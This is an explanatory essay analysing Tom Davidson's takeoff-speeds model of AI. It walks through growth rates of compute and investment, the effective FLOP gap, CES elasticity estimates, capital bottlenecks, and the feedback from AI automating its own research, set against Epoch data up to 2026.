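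The forum post that updated the model with Epoch's growth figures applied this kind of reasoning to tasks in AI research. It assumed that AI from late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could do 2.5 percent of those tasks. It kept Davidson's gap of four OOMs and his two OOMs between 1 and 20 percent, so its requirement for full automation fell from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Its units differ slightly because it counts FLOP with 2022 algorithms. For its faster and slower scenarios, it varied the distance between 1 percent and full automation from 4.5 to eight OOMs, but it offered little new evidence about the gap. Its lower requirement depends mainly on its estimate of how much research AI could do in 2024, which it acknowledged was hard to measure.

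## How fast spending on AI grows in the model

The time it takes to cross the effective FLOP gap depends on how fast people increase spending on the largest training run, on chip research and on algorithm research. In the Full Takeoff Model, all three grow faster after wake-up, when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks and governments, investors and large technology companies recognise how much it could earn. With Davidson's best-guess settings, wake-up requires a training run of about 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, 1.3 orders of magnitude below the 20 percent threshold.

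He introduced wake-up because investment in AI looked far too small given what AI might be worth. He thought systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion and research on those chips at a few billion. He expected investors to notice the mismatch by the time AI was producing trillions of dollars, and probably much earlier because of impressive demonstrations. He thought they would very likely have noticed by the time AI could automate 20 percent of tasks.

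Astral Codex Ten describes wake-up as a discontinuity: a few risk-tolerant investors pay for training runs before it, and everyone wants to afterward. The model switches to higher growth rates at wake-up without representing the source of the money, which could be outside investors or revenue from AI products.

### The growth rates and where they come from

Davidson gives a central estimate and a range for each kind of investment. For the share of chips, the ends of the range are the most extreme values he could imagine. For the other kinds, he would be surprised by a value outside the range.

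| Kind of investment | Growth per year after wake-up | Range | Doubling time at the central rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips worldwide | 22 percent | 10 to 40 percent | 3.2 years |
| Share of those chips in the largest run | 72 percent | 55 to 450 percent | 1 year |
| Spending on hardware research | 17 percent | 8 to 35 percent | 4.1 years |
| Human labour in software research | 25 percent | 15 to 40 percent | 2.8 years |

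The figure for chips assumes that buyers will take everything factories can make, so production sets the limit. Davidson therefore measures growth in chip spending by the number of chips, ignoring any rise in price. He looked at industries that had expanded under strong demand. Revenue at TSMC, which makes chips for other companies, grew 14 percent a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29 percent a year from 2019 to 2021. Munitions output grew 20 to 45 percent a year during the Second World War in most of the countries he examined. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, which implies growth of 14 to 35 percent a year if the number of factories doubles in that time. He averaged rough ranges based on these three cases and got 22 percent a year. The wartime comparison is probably too generous, because governments could refit existing factories to make munitions, while advanced chips need a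 much more complicated supply chain.

The share of chips used in the largest run can rise faster, since a developer only has to use more of the chips that already exist. The *Takeoff speeds report* sets a realistic maximum of 10 percent of the FLOP the world could perform in a year, for example 30 percent of all chips for four months. That maximum was about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on Drew Lohn's estimate for discrete graphics processors, roughly three OOMs above PaLM. It was about four OOMs above PaLM if every processor is counted, including those in phones. Davidson expected spending on the largest run to grow 400-fold by 2030, from about $10 million to $4 billion. This would close roughly two OOMs of the gap between PaLM and the maximum, leaving one or two.

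To estimate the speed, he started with the period from 2012 to 2018, when the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. He attributed part of this growth, about 150 percent a year, to a rising share of chips going to those runs. He expected slower growth after wake-up, because it is hard to spread one training run across many more chips. He guessed at a tenfold increase every two years, though he could imagine a hundredfold increase in one.

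He worried that a single company might buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia, train a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it, and cross a gap of two OOMs at once. Such a jump would be impossible if developers had already scaled up before AI became very capable. But scaling up early could bring wake-up, and therefore AGI, forward by many years.

Spending on hardware research had been growing by only about 4 or 5 percent a year. Davidson chose 17 percent for a world trying much harder, based on past periods of rapid growth. American defence research spending grew by 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and research spending at Nvidia and at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, grew by 17 to 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2021.

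The faster spending takes years to have its full effect, because progress in the model depends on all the research ever done and one year's budget is a small part of the total. If spending had grown by 5 percent a year for a long time before wake-up, the accumulated total would equal 20 years of spending at the current rate. After t years of faster growth, that total grows at

e^(0.17t) ÷ (20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) ÷ 0.17)

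a year. This is 5 percent at wake-up, 7.7 percent after four years and 10.5 percent after eight. Davidson estimates that each doubling of accumulated spending doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, so chips improve by 25 percent a year at first and by about 53 percent after eight years. He thought this might be too slow, because spending on chip research could also jump once by a factor of two or more.

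The estimate for software research is based on a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who measured the field's growth by how many people wrote machine-learning papers. After adjusting his numbers for inflation, Davidson got growth from 2012 to 2020 of 20 percent a year in computer vision, 36 percent in language processing and 42 percent in research on graphs. He thought the higher figures were probably too high, partly because a new author isn't always a full-time researcher. He used 20 percent before wake-up and 25 percent after it, so wake-up changes software research much less than hardware research. Software then improves by about 31 percent a year. The model also moves computing power into research after wake-up, and the share of the world's compute that runs AI working on software rises quickly to about 20 percent.

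### The ceilings

Spending on the largest run stops growing faster than the economy when it reaches about 1 percent of world output, because the model assumes that the world spends at most 10 percent of its output on chips and that one run uses at most 10 percent of those chips. Davidson based the chip limit on wages, which are about 60 percent of output. If AI did most of the work that human brains do now, people might pay a similar amount to rent the chips it ran on. He lowered the 60 percent to 10 to allow for other costs and for work that still needed physical inputs.

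Cotra's ceiling on spending for the largest training run was 1 percent of American output, about 0.25 percent of the world's. In Davidson's simulations, developers usually train AGI before the cost of a run reaches his ceiling.

His two accounts give different limits on hardware research spending. The limit is 1 percent of world output in the summary and 3 percent, or about $2.5 trillion, in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Spending starts at about $70 billion and grows by 17 percent a year, so it would reach the lower limit after about 15 years and the higher one after 21. Neither limit matters much if takeoff lasts less than a decade.

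### Three times a year or twice a year

The summary gives two inconsistent growth rates for the share of chips in the largest run, "~3X per year" and 72 percent. A continuously compounded rate of 72 percent multiplies the share by e^0.72, or about 2.05, in a year. Tripling it in a year requires a rate of about 110 percent.

Both numbers have a source in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Its discussion of the share proposes a tenfold increase every two years, which it converts to 110 percent. But when the report adds up its growth rates, it uses 75 percent for the share and 22 percent for chips, for a total of 97 percent for spending on the largest run. The growth rates in the summary also fit the lower figure. With 72 percent, effective compute at first grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, as Davidson says, while with 110 percent it would grow by more than 0.8. His totals therefore use a share that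 roughly doubles each year. The summary's description of the simulation repeats the tripling, however, so the simulation may use the higher rate.

The choice between 72 and 110 percent growth makes little difference when the gap is wide, because at either rate the share can rise by only about one OOM before it reaches its limit. Reaching the limit takes 3.2 years at 72 percent and 2.1 years at 110 percent.

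### Crossing the gap without help from AI

Davidson first calculated how long takeoff would last if people invested as he expected but AI did none of the research. In the calculation below, the share of chips rises until it reaches its limit after 3.2 years. The rates for FLOP per dollar are averages from the formula for hardware research.

| Component | Growth per year while the share rises | Growth per year afterwards |
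|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 22 percent | 22 percent |
| Share in the largest run | 72 percent | 0 |
| FLOP per dollar | 30 percent | 43 percent |
| Software | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Total | 155 percent | 96 percent |
| Total in OOMs | 0.7 | 0.4 |

One OOM is 230 percent growth when measured in natural logarithms, because the natural logarithm of ten is 2.3. Effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year for the first 3.2 years, or about 2.2 OOMs in total. If the gap is four OOMs, the remaining 1.8 take about 4.4 years at the slower speed, so the total is 7.6 years. Davidson rounds this to eight years, an average of half an OOM a year.

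A gap of two OOMs takes 2 ÷ 0.7, or 2.9 years, because developers cross all of it while the share of chips is still rising. Halving the gap therefore shortens takeoff by much more than half. The length of takeoff also depends on how much further the share can rise. Four OOMs would take ten years, at 0.4 OOMs a year, if the share could rise no further, but under six years if it could still rise by two OOMs.

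The Full Takeoff Model predicts slower progress than this calculation. With AI automation switched off, crossing four OOMs takes about 12 years in the model, because it includes bottlenecks that the simple version leaves out. For example, there is a delay between designing better chips and producing them, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress.

### What has happened since 2023

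The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than Davidson assumed. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, published in 2024, estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Davidson's forecast of a 400-fold rise in spending by 2030 means that spending grows 2.1-fold a year, and compute about 2.7-fold once better chips are included. Even his rates for the years just after wake-up give compute growth of only about 3.3-fold a year. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch's database and runs to August 2026, shows the compute in the largest runs still growing exponentially, although the estimates for recent models are uncertain.

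The number of chips in each run accounts for about 40 percent of this growth, or 48 percent among the five largest models, according to Epoch AI. If the growth is four times a year, a 40 percent share means 1.7 times as many chips each year. Epoch AI also found that the training runs of leading language models had grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Together, these figures imply that a leading developer uses about 2.4 times as much chip time each year. Davidson's rates after wake-up imply 2.6 times.

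Longer training runs cannot keep adding to the growth of training compute. Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic and that developers will reach this length around 2027. After that, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

None of this shows a sudden acceleration in 2023. Training compute had grown about eightfold a year from 2012 to 2018, twice the factor in Epoch's later estimate. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* also cites earlier signs of a possible slowdown. A February 2022 Epoch paper found slower growth among large models, and Lohn found a slowing trend after about 2017. Training runs have since become so large that sustaining the same percentage growth takes far more money.

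Capital spending shows the change in investors' behaviour more clearly. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, much of it for AI. If only $100 billion of that went on AI chips, a deliberately low figure, the AI chip market would be five times the $20 billion in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Over about four years, that is growth of 40 percent a year, the top of Davidson's range. The comparison has two weaknesses. Some of the extra money pays for higher prices, which he excluded. Sales of AI chips can also grow faster than the world's total production of computing power, because AI chips can take factory capacity from other chips, as he thought they were already doing in 2022.

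The share of chips in the largest run is harder to follow because it depends on how much computing power everyone else has. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, its share doubles each year if the world's computing power doubles, but rises by only a third if computing power triples. Extending Lohn's estimate gives a rough idea of how much room the share has left to grow. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts PaLM's training run at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Four years of fourfold growth would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. If the world's computing power doubled each year from Lohn's figure of 2 × 10²⁸, 10 percent of it would now be about 3 × 10²⁸. That would leave 1.8 OOMs, or 1.4 if computing power grew at the slower pace Davidson assumed. He expected the room to shrink this far only by 2030. But Lohn's figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, so developers might have less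 than half an OOM left or more than two.

Investors are in effect already behaving as if wake-up has occurred. Spending on the largest runs is growing about as fast as Davidson expected after wake-up, and spending on chips is probably growing faster. The model would have triggered wake-up much later, when AI can do 6 percent of the work. With his best-guess settings, that takes about two OOMs more compute than the 3 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP of the largest runs in 2026. On the model's curve, AI trained with the compute of those runs can't automate anything, which is hard to reconcile with how widely people use it. One explanation is that the settings require too much compute. If full automation takes 2 × 10³² FLOP, the figure in the forum post that updated the model for AI research, the same curve puts 6 percent at about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs in late 2024. Another explanation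 is that investors act on what they expect AI to do and don't wait until it can do 6 percent of the work.

The timing of the wake-up also affects the length of takeoff. An early wake-up makes AGI arrive sooner, but developers are then already using a larger share of the available chips when AI reaches 20 percent automation. That share has less room to rise afterward, so going from 20 percent to full automation takes longer.

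### Investment without incentives

The model doesn't include companies weighing the cost of a training run against the profit they expect from it. Davidson acknowledges this and calls his assumptions about investment "hacky". After wake-up, spending on chips grows at the chosen rate regardless of how much money AI products make or lose. In reality, if competition drove prices so low that developers kept little of the value they created, they might be unable to raise money for much larger runs, even if everyone understood what AI could do. Investors in the model also can't lose interest, because wake-up happens once and never reverses.

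He justifies the growth rates by appealing to incentives. If a developer is about to spend $1 trillion on chips for a training run, research that doubles FLOP per dollar is worth up to $500 billion, because it halves the cost of the same run. The whole semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion on research. Investors would therefore have good reason to spend much more, but this argument does not establish how quickly they would do so or when they would stop.

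Davidson allowed for some of these connections when he ran the simulation thousands of times with different parameters. If spending in one area of AI grew quickly, it usually grew quickly in the others, and investment tended to grow faster when AGI took less compute, because it would start from a lower base. These links make the scenarios more consistent, but spending still doesn't depend on profit. *GATE*, a later model from Epoch, derives investment from its expected benefits.

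## How much output rises when only some tasks are automated

In the Full Takeoff Model, effective compute grows partly because investment rises. It also grows because AI automates some of the work in research and in the wider economy, where faster growth pays for more chips. The strength of this second effect depends on how much output rises when AI does some tasks and people still have to do the others.

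### Concentrating people on fewer tasks

Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks, people spread their time evenly over them, and AI takes over half. If everyone moves to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as much labour. AI must produce at least as much on each of its tasks as people now produce on each of theirs, because otherwise firms would gain by moving some people back to those tasks. Output therefore at least doubles on every task and in total.

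If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the same reasoning gives

minimum effect = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

Automating 20 percent of tasks raises output by at least 1.25 times, and automating 75 percent raises it by at least four times.

AI will probably do much better than this minimum, since developers can run far more copies than there were workers. The value of the extra work depends on the tasks that people still do. A law firm whose lawyers can negotiate only a hundred contracts a day gains little from drafting two million a day instead of one million.

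### The CES formula

Economists describe this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms shift toward an input when it becomes cheaper relative to another. An elasticity of 0.67 means that if a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to others, firms use about 0.67 percent more of it relative to the others. When the elasticity is below one, firms spend a smaller share of their money on a task as it becomes cheaper.

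A CES function assumes that the elasticity is the same however much of each input firms use. With a share x of tasks automated, a simple version without machines is

Y = [x × A^ρ + (1 − x) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, A is output on each task that AI does, and H is output on each task that people do, all measured relative to their level before automation, so Y starts at 1. ρ (rho) sets the elasticity, which is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). As ρ falls towards minus infinity, tasks have to be combined in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. As ρ rises to zero, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of one, and enough of one task can always make up for scarcity in another.

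Since people concentrate on the remaining tasks, H is 1 ÷ (1 − x). If A is the same, Y is also 1 ÷ (1 − x), which is the minimum. If AI output is unlimited and ρ is negative, A^ρ falls to zero and the first term disappears. That leaves

maximum effect = [1 ÷ (1 − x)]^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.67 and makes the power 3. Automating half of all tasks can then raise output by at most a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A more negative ρ lowers this maximum and leaves the minimum unchanged.

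| ρ | Elasticity | Power | 20 percent automated | 50 percent automated | 75 percent automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 1.25 to 3.8 | 2 to 64 | 4 to 4,096 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.25 to 1.95 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 64 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 to 1.6 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 16 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.4 | 2 to 2.8 | 4 to 8 |

Output approaches the maximum slowly. Suppose AI has taken over half of the tasks and ρ is −0.5. If AI produces ten times as much on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, total output is 4.6 times its original level. If AI produces 100 times as much, total output is 6.6 times its original level. The automated tasks then account for only 9 percent of the value of output, so raising AI's output by another 10 percent would increase total output by less than 1 percent.

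This is a version of the Baumol effect, in which activities that become more productive shrink as a share of the economy relative to those that do not. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares it to agriculture's share of output shrinking while those of education and healthcare grow. The report first works through the simpler Cobb-Douglas form, in which automated tasks keep their share of output. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, or about 2.7-fold, AI adds 30 percentage points to annual economic growth once it does 60 percent of cognitive tasks. With a negative ρ, AI would have to do more than 60 percent of cognitive tasks to add that much growth.

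### The evidence for rho

Davidson says the empirical evidence he used is only weakly relevant. No economy has automated half of its cognitive work in a few years, so economists have to infer the elasticity from smaller or different changes.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points to a large literature on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, including estimates both above and below one. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated about 1.25, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. Davidson's 0.67 is within Oberfield and Raval's range, but with an elasticity of 1.25, output would have no maximum.

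Neither study measures ρ, which describes how far more of one task, such as drafting, can make up for too little of another, such as negotiating, even if AI can replace people completely within an automated task. The elasticity between capital and labour can differ from the elasticity between tasks because firms use more capital partly by giving machines new tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) notes that in a well-known model of automation by Acemoglu and Restrepo, the elasticity between labour and machines depends on the share of tasks already automated. An estimate from today's economy might therefore not apply to one in which AI does most of the work.

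Extrapolating from small changes is also risky. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a reply to an argument about AI's effect on growth, criticises using the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate the elasticity between remote and other work. The tasks that moved online were those best suited to remote work, so they are weak evidence about other tasks, and government stimulus supported output at the same time. The comment adds that the elasticity could start high but fall quickly as remote labour becomes abundant.

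The value of ρ in the CES formula is hard to estimate from small changes in AI output. Suppose AI does half of the tasks and produces as much on each as people do on theirs. If AI output then rises by 10 percent, total output rises by 4.9 percent in the Cobb-Douglas form and 4.8 percent with ρ at −0.5. Economists could hardly detect that difference in real data. But if AI output rises 1,000-fold, total output rises 32-fold in the Cobb-Douglas form and less than fourfold with ρ at −0.5.

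### Weak links

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Models of weak links are also called O-ring models, a name that *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces to the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, in which a defective gasket destroyed a complex machine whose other parts worked.

In work from 2026, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculated what would have happened to American private business if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their historical rates. They found that 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the amount of labour and capital used) up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines doing the same tasks would have added little, because growth came mostly from moving more tasks to machines.

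The 87 percent figure depends on their model of how tasks combine, since nobody can observe how the economy would have developed without those decades of automation. It still supports the prediction that very capable AI confined to a fixed set of tasks would soon stop raising output much. It also suggests that continued automation can sustain growth for a long time, even with many weak links.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the dispute over what this implies for AI. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, AI can automate both the production of goods and the search for new ideas, but growth is slower because tasks are poor substitutes for one another and human labour improves slowly. In another 2026 model, by Davidson and colleagues, growth can keep accelerating without limit (a growth singularity) despite such bottlenecks, but only if automation spreads fast enough.

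The speed of automation matters because the share of tasks left to people limits how much AI can raise output. With ρ at −0.5, each halving of that share raises the limit eightfold. If the share shrinks by 10 percent a year, the limit grows by about 37 percent a year, and output can keep up if AI output grows quickly enough. The limit stops rising if the share stops shrinking.

Economists who expect much faster growth emphasise the last tasks to be automated. In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that automating these tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so it is hard to construct a scenario in which full automation is possible but growth never becomes explosive. They compare different values of ρ, always assuming that full automation would raise output 100-fold.

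In the CES formula, the gains from automation come later when ρ is more negative. Suppose AI produces 100 times as much on each task as people did before automation, and displaced workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks. When AI does 90 percent of tasks, output is 68 times its original level if ρ is −0.5 but only 30 times if ρ is −2. Full automation raises it to 100 times in both cases. If AI took over a tenth of all tasks each year, output in the final year would rise by half with ρ at −0.5 and more than triple with ρ at −2.

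Erdil and Besiroglu take the objection that automation could be slow more seriously, but they still think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They note that it would require a large gap between the compute and data needed for AI that starts to accelerate growth and for AI that can automate everything. This gap is similar to Davidson's effective FLOP gap.

Tasks that AI appears to have taken over can also leave work for people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models AI carrying out a chain of tasks and a person checking the final output. It assumes, but does not estimate, an elasticity of substitution below one between this checking, manual labour and capital. Under that assumption, improvements in AI would be worth less if firms could not also get the output checked.

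### Tasks that only machines and equipment can do

So far the formula has included only people and AI. The Full Takeoff Model also includes a fixed share of tasks that only physical capital, such as factories, vehicles and laboratory equipment, can do. Capital has half the weight in producing goods and services and 30 percent in hardware research.

Tasks that require equipment limit output even when AI can do all cognitive work. Davidson estimates that with unlimited AGIs but no additional capital, world output would rise about sixfold and hardware research about 100-fold. He calls this a "wild guess". He chose values of ρ that make a shortage of equipment restrict world output much more than research, because of a thought experiment in which someone uploads the smartest people to computers and runs billions of copies at 100 times normal speed. He thought the copies could speed up research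 enormously but could not increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much with existing technology.

The CES formula roughly reproduces both numbers. If capital has a weight of α and its output stays fixed while cognitive work becomes unlimited, total output rises by a factor of α^(1/ρ). For world output, a weight of 0.5 and a ρ of −0.4 give a 5.7-fold rise. For hardware research, a weight of 0.3 and a ρ of −0.25 give a 123-fold rise. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* puts the limit on the rise in world output at about fourfold, which matches the formula if ρ is −0.5.

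With fixed capital, the gains from partial automation are much smaller than in the version without capital. The table below uses the gains in cognitive work calculated earlier for a ρ of −0.5, then combines cognitive work with capital using equal weights and a ρ of −0.4.

| Share of cognitive tasks automated | Rise in cognitive work | Rise in world output with fixed capital |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 to 1.95 times | 1.1 to 1.4 times |
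| 50 percent | 2 to 8 times | 1.4 to 2.3 times |
| 75 percent | 4 to 64 times | 1.8 to 3.7 times |
| 100 percent | no limit | up to 5.7 times |

Davidson's weight of 0.5 for cognitive work probably makes the limit on world output too high. About half of world output goes to labour, but this includes physical labour, which his model ignores. He acknowledges that the weight is therefore too high for the world as a whole, but he kept it because he cared more about the semiconductor industry, where cognitive work matters more. If cognitive work had a weight of 0.4, and everything else were as hard to replace as capital, the limit would fall from 5.7-fold to 3.6-fold.

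In the model, capital also grows, because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. Suppose machines wear out at 5 percent a year and the stock of them grows by 3 percent, so investment equals 8 percent of the stock. If output rises sixfold and people invest the same share of it, investment rises to 48 percent of the stock, which then grows by 43 percent a year. This assumes that machine-making industries can expand as easily as the rest of the economy.

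*The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, a post on LessWrong, models the transition sector by sector and limits each sector's output by its installed equipment. In a simpler calculation, it estimates that the economy would take about five years to double, or about 12 if investment were only 0.1 percent of GDP. The difference is fairly small because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of the investment rate. On these estimates, a shortage of machines would delay growth by years but would not stop it.

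Bottlenecks would last longer if production needed something that neither AI nor new machines could supply. Korinek and Suh show that fixed factors such as minerals can eventually stop growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work that people do now, and defines a task as a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of doing slightly more of it, also grows without limit. If computing power is finite, people may keep some physical bottleneck tasks because automating them is too expensive. If computing power is unlimited, the paper's argument that people keep work requires at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate. The paper assumes that physical bottlenecks exist, and sufficiently capable robots would weaken that assumption.

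### Moving displaced workers to other tasks

The minimum effect of automation comes entirely from people moving to other tasks. If AI takes over half of the tasks and merely matches what people used to produce on them, while the displaced workers do nothing, total output does not change. If AI output is unlimited but nobody moves, the maximum is

[1 ÷ (1 − x)]^(1/(−ρ))

If displaced workers don't move to other tasks, the exponent is 1 smaller than if they all do. With ρ at −0.5, automating half of all tasks then raises output at most fourfold instead of eightfold. If half of the displaced workers move, the maximum is sixfold.

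The Full Takeoff Model assumes that workers displaced by automation move to other tasks immediately, so there is no unemployment until AI can do everything. Davidson recognises that this is unrealistic. If workers took time to move, fewer people would be working on improving AI than the model assumes, and full automation would come later. This was one reason he expected takeoff to last about 30 percent longer than in his simulations.

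The assumption is more reasonable when AI takes over only part of a job. A programmer whose AI tool writes routine code can spend the time saved on design without changing employers, but a truck driver replaced by a self-driving vehicle may need new training or a job in another city. Davidson thought AI was unlikely to replace whole jobs in AI research, so he expected delays in reallocating workers to matter less there than in the wider economy.

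Differences in skill could make the delays permanent for some people. Korinek and Suh also model workers who differ in skills and in how easily AI can replace them. In that version, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever higher wages while automation makes most other workers' labour less valuable. The remaining human tasks would then depend on the few people able to do them, and output would rise by less than predicted by a formula that treats all workers as interchangeable.

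## Partial automation of software and hardware research

Partial automation by AI raises output in ordinary industries. In AI research, it also speeds up improvements in software and chips, so the next training run uses more effective compute and AI can take over more tasks. In the Full Takeoff Model, this feedback loop more than halves the length of takeoff.

### The feedback loop

According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, better software makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can do more kinds of research task. It also lets the same hardware run more copies of the AI, so AI gets more done on the tasks it has already taken over. Cheaper chips have the same two effects. Both effects increase the amount of research, which further improves software and chips.

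In the simplest version of the model, which has no bottlenecks, research input grows at the rate

g(research input) = (1 − f) × g(people) + f × g(effective compute running AI)

where f is the share of research tasks that AI does. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 23 percent a year and the effective compute used to run AI researchers grows by 100 percent. Research input grows by 23 percent a year when AI does none of the tasks, by 42 percent when it does a quarter of them and by 100 percent when it does them all. Research input also jumps each time AI takes over a task, if many more copies work on it than people did before.

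The model multiplies these gains by those from rising investment. If investment doubles the inputs to chip research and AI doubles what those inputs achieve, total input rises fourfold. Davidson estimates that automation becomes significant compared with rising investment once AI does about 25 percent of cognitive tasks. Automation's effect on spending, through economic growth, becomes significant only at about 45 percent. Bottlenecks would raise both figures somewhat.

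### How much progress research buys

Davidson converts research into progress with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which each improvement takes more effort than the last. Each time cumulative research doubles, the technology doubles r times, where r is the returns to research. The higher r is, the more slowly ideas become harder to find.

For hardware, Davidson divided the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending, adjusted for inflation. The spending data came mainly from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb.

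| Period | Growth of cumulative spending per year | Growth of FLOP per dollar per year | Returns r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2018 | 7.9 percent | 53 percent | 6.7 |
| 1970 to 2008 | 8.5 percent | 61 percent | 7.1 |
| 2008 to 2018 | 5.4 percent | 23 percent | 4.3 |
| 2006 to 2022, graphics processors only | 5.4 percent | 28 percent | 5.2 |

He chose 5.2, the figure for graphics processors. Returns have fallen since 2008, and the model reduces r towards zero as chips approach physical limits. He counted the research spending of the whole semiconductor industry. Research on AI chips is a much smaller field, where spending could rise faster, so he thought the model might underestimate progress in the short term. Over longer periods, the model might overestimate progress, because chips also depend on advances in electronics and materials science.

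The estimate for software is much weaker. The compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 52 percent a year. Research on computer vision had grown by about 20 percent a year, so r was about 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, in line with Cotra's allowance for slower progress towards transformative AI. He also thought progress might be faster in the areas that people choose to measure. One reason for a higher r is that some new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

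The choice of research field affects the result as much as the halving does. If Davidson had used the 42 percent annual growth of machine-learning research on graphs, the same calculation would have given about 1.25 without any adjustment.

Halving r also kept Davidson's forecast close to Cotra's assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, though most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years. Davidson called his assumption conservative and estimated that a more aggressive one would bring AGI forward by two to five years. In the simulations, he varied r for software between 0.8 and 5.

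Each doubling of FLOP per dollar (r of 5.2) takes about 14 percent more research than the previous one, while each doubling of software efficiency (r of 1.25) takes 74 percent more. Software progress therefore depends more on a growing supply of researchers, which AI could provide.

### The penalty for adding researchers

Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it with an exponent λ (lambda) below one:

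effective research in a year = (research input)^λ

If λ were 0.7, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 62 percent faster, and having ten times as many would make it five times as fast.

Historical data cannot easily separate this penalty from the difficulty of finding ideas, because they give only a rough estimate of how much progress followed a given growth in research, which depends on r × λ. A forecaster who lowers λ therefore has to raise r to fit the same history, so a forecast of steady growth hardly changes. The penalty matters when research input rises suddenly, as it would if AI supplied many new researchers within a year or two. A stronger penalty then makes the immediate gain smaller and delays the rest.

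Davidson ranked this penalty third among the parameters that affect takeoff, after the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap and ahead of the returns to software. He had little evidence about whether AI copies would duplicate each other's work more or less than people do. Copies of one model might all have the same ideas, but they could also share results more easily.

### The effect on takeoff

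With Davidson's best-guess settings, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five if the model includes research automation. This automation therefore makes effective compute grow about 2.5 times as fast on average during takeoff.

A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose that automation speeds up the growth of effective compute by its minimum effect, 1 ÷ (1 − x), and that x rises evenly with the logarithm of compute. Each step then takes (1 − x) times as long as it would without AI. The average of 1 − x between 20 and 100 percent is 0.4, so a gap that would take 12 years without AI takes 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 years.

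The close match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores both the extra output from running many copies, which would shorten takeoff, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would lengthen it. The calculation still shows automation speeding up, taking 3.6 years to go from 20 to 60 percent and only 1.2 years to go from 60 to 100 percent.

The simulations accelerate in the same way. When Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different parameters, he got these median doubling times for chips and software:

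| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

Ten years before full automation, progress is close to its historical pace, and five years before, it is only slightly faster. If the model is right, people measuring progress in chips and software would see clear evidence of acceleration only in the last few years before full automation. The last row is the least reliable, because delays in making new chips and training new models matter most when doublings take a few months.

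### Whether research tasks come first

The Full Takeoff Model sets slightly lower training requirements for research tasks than for the rest of the economy. By the time AI can automate 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it might already have automated 40 percent of the tasks in AI research. Automation would then multiply research input by at least 1.67 instead of 1.25. In Davidson's simulations, allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate shortened the median takeoff from about four years to about three.

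*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* gives several reasons to expect this. AI research involves a lot of programming, and computers can often check whether code works. Many research goals have benchmarks that measure progress. The work takes place almost entirely on computers, so it needs few robots and fewer changes to physical workflows. AI developers also have the skills and the incentive to remove the remaining obstacles. Davidson adds that a developer can use AI in its own research without waiting for regulators or winning customers' trust.

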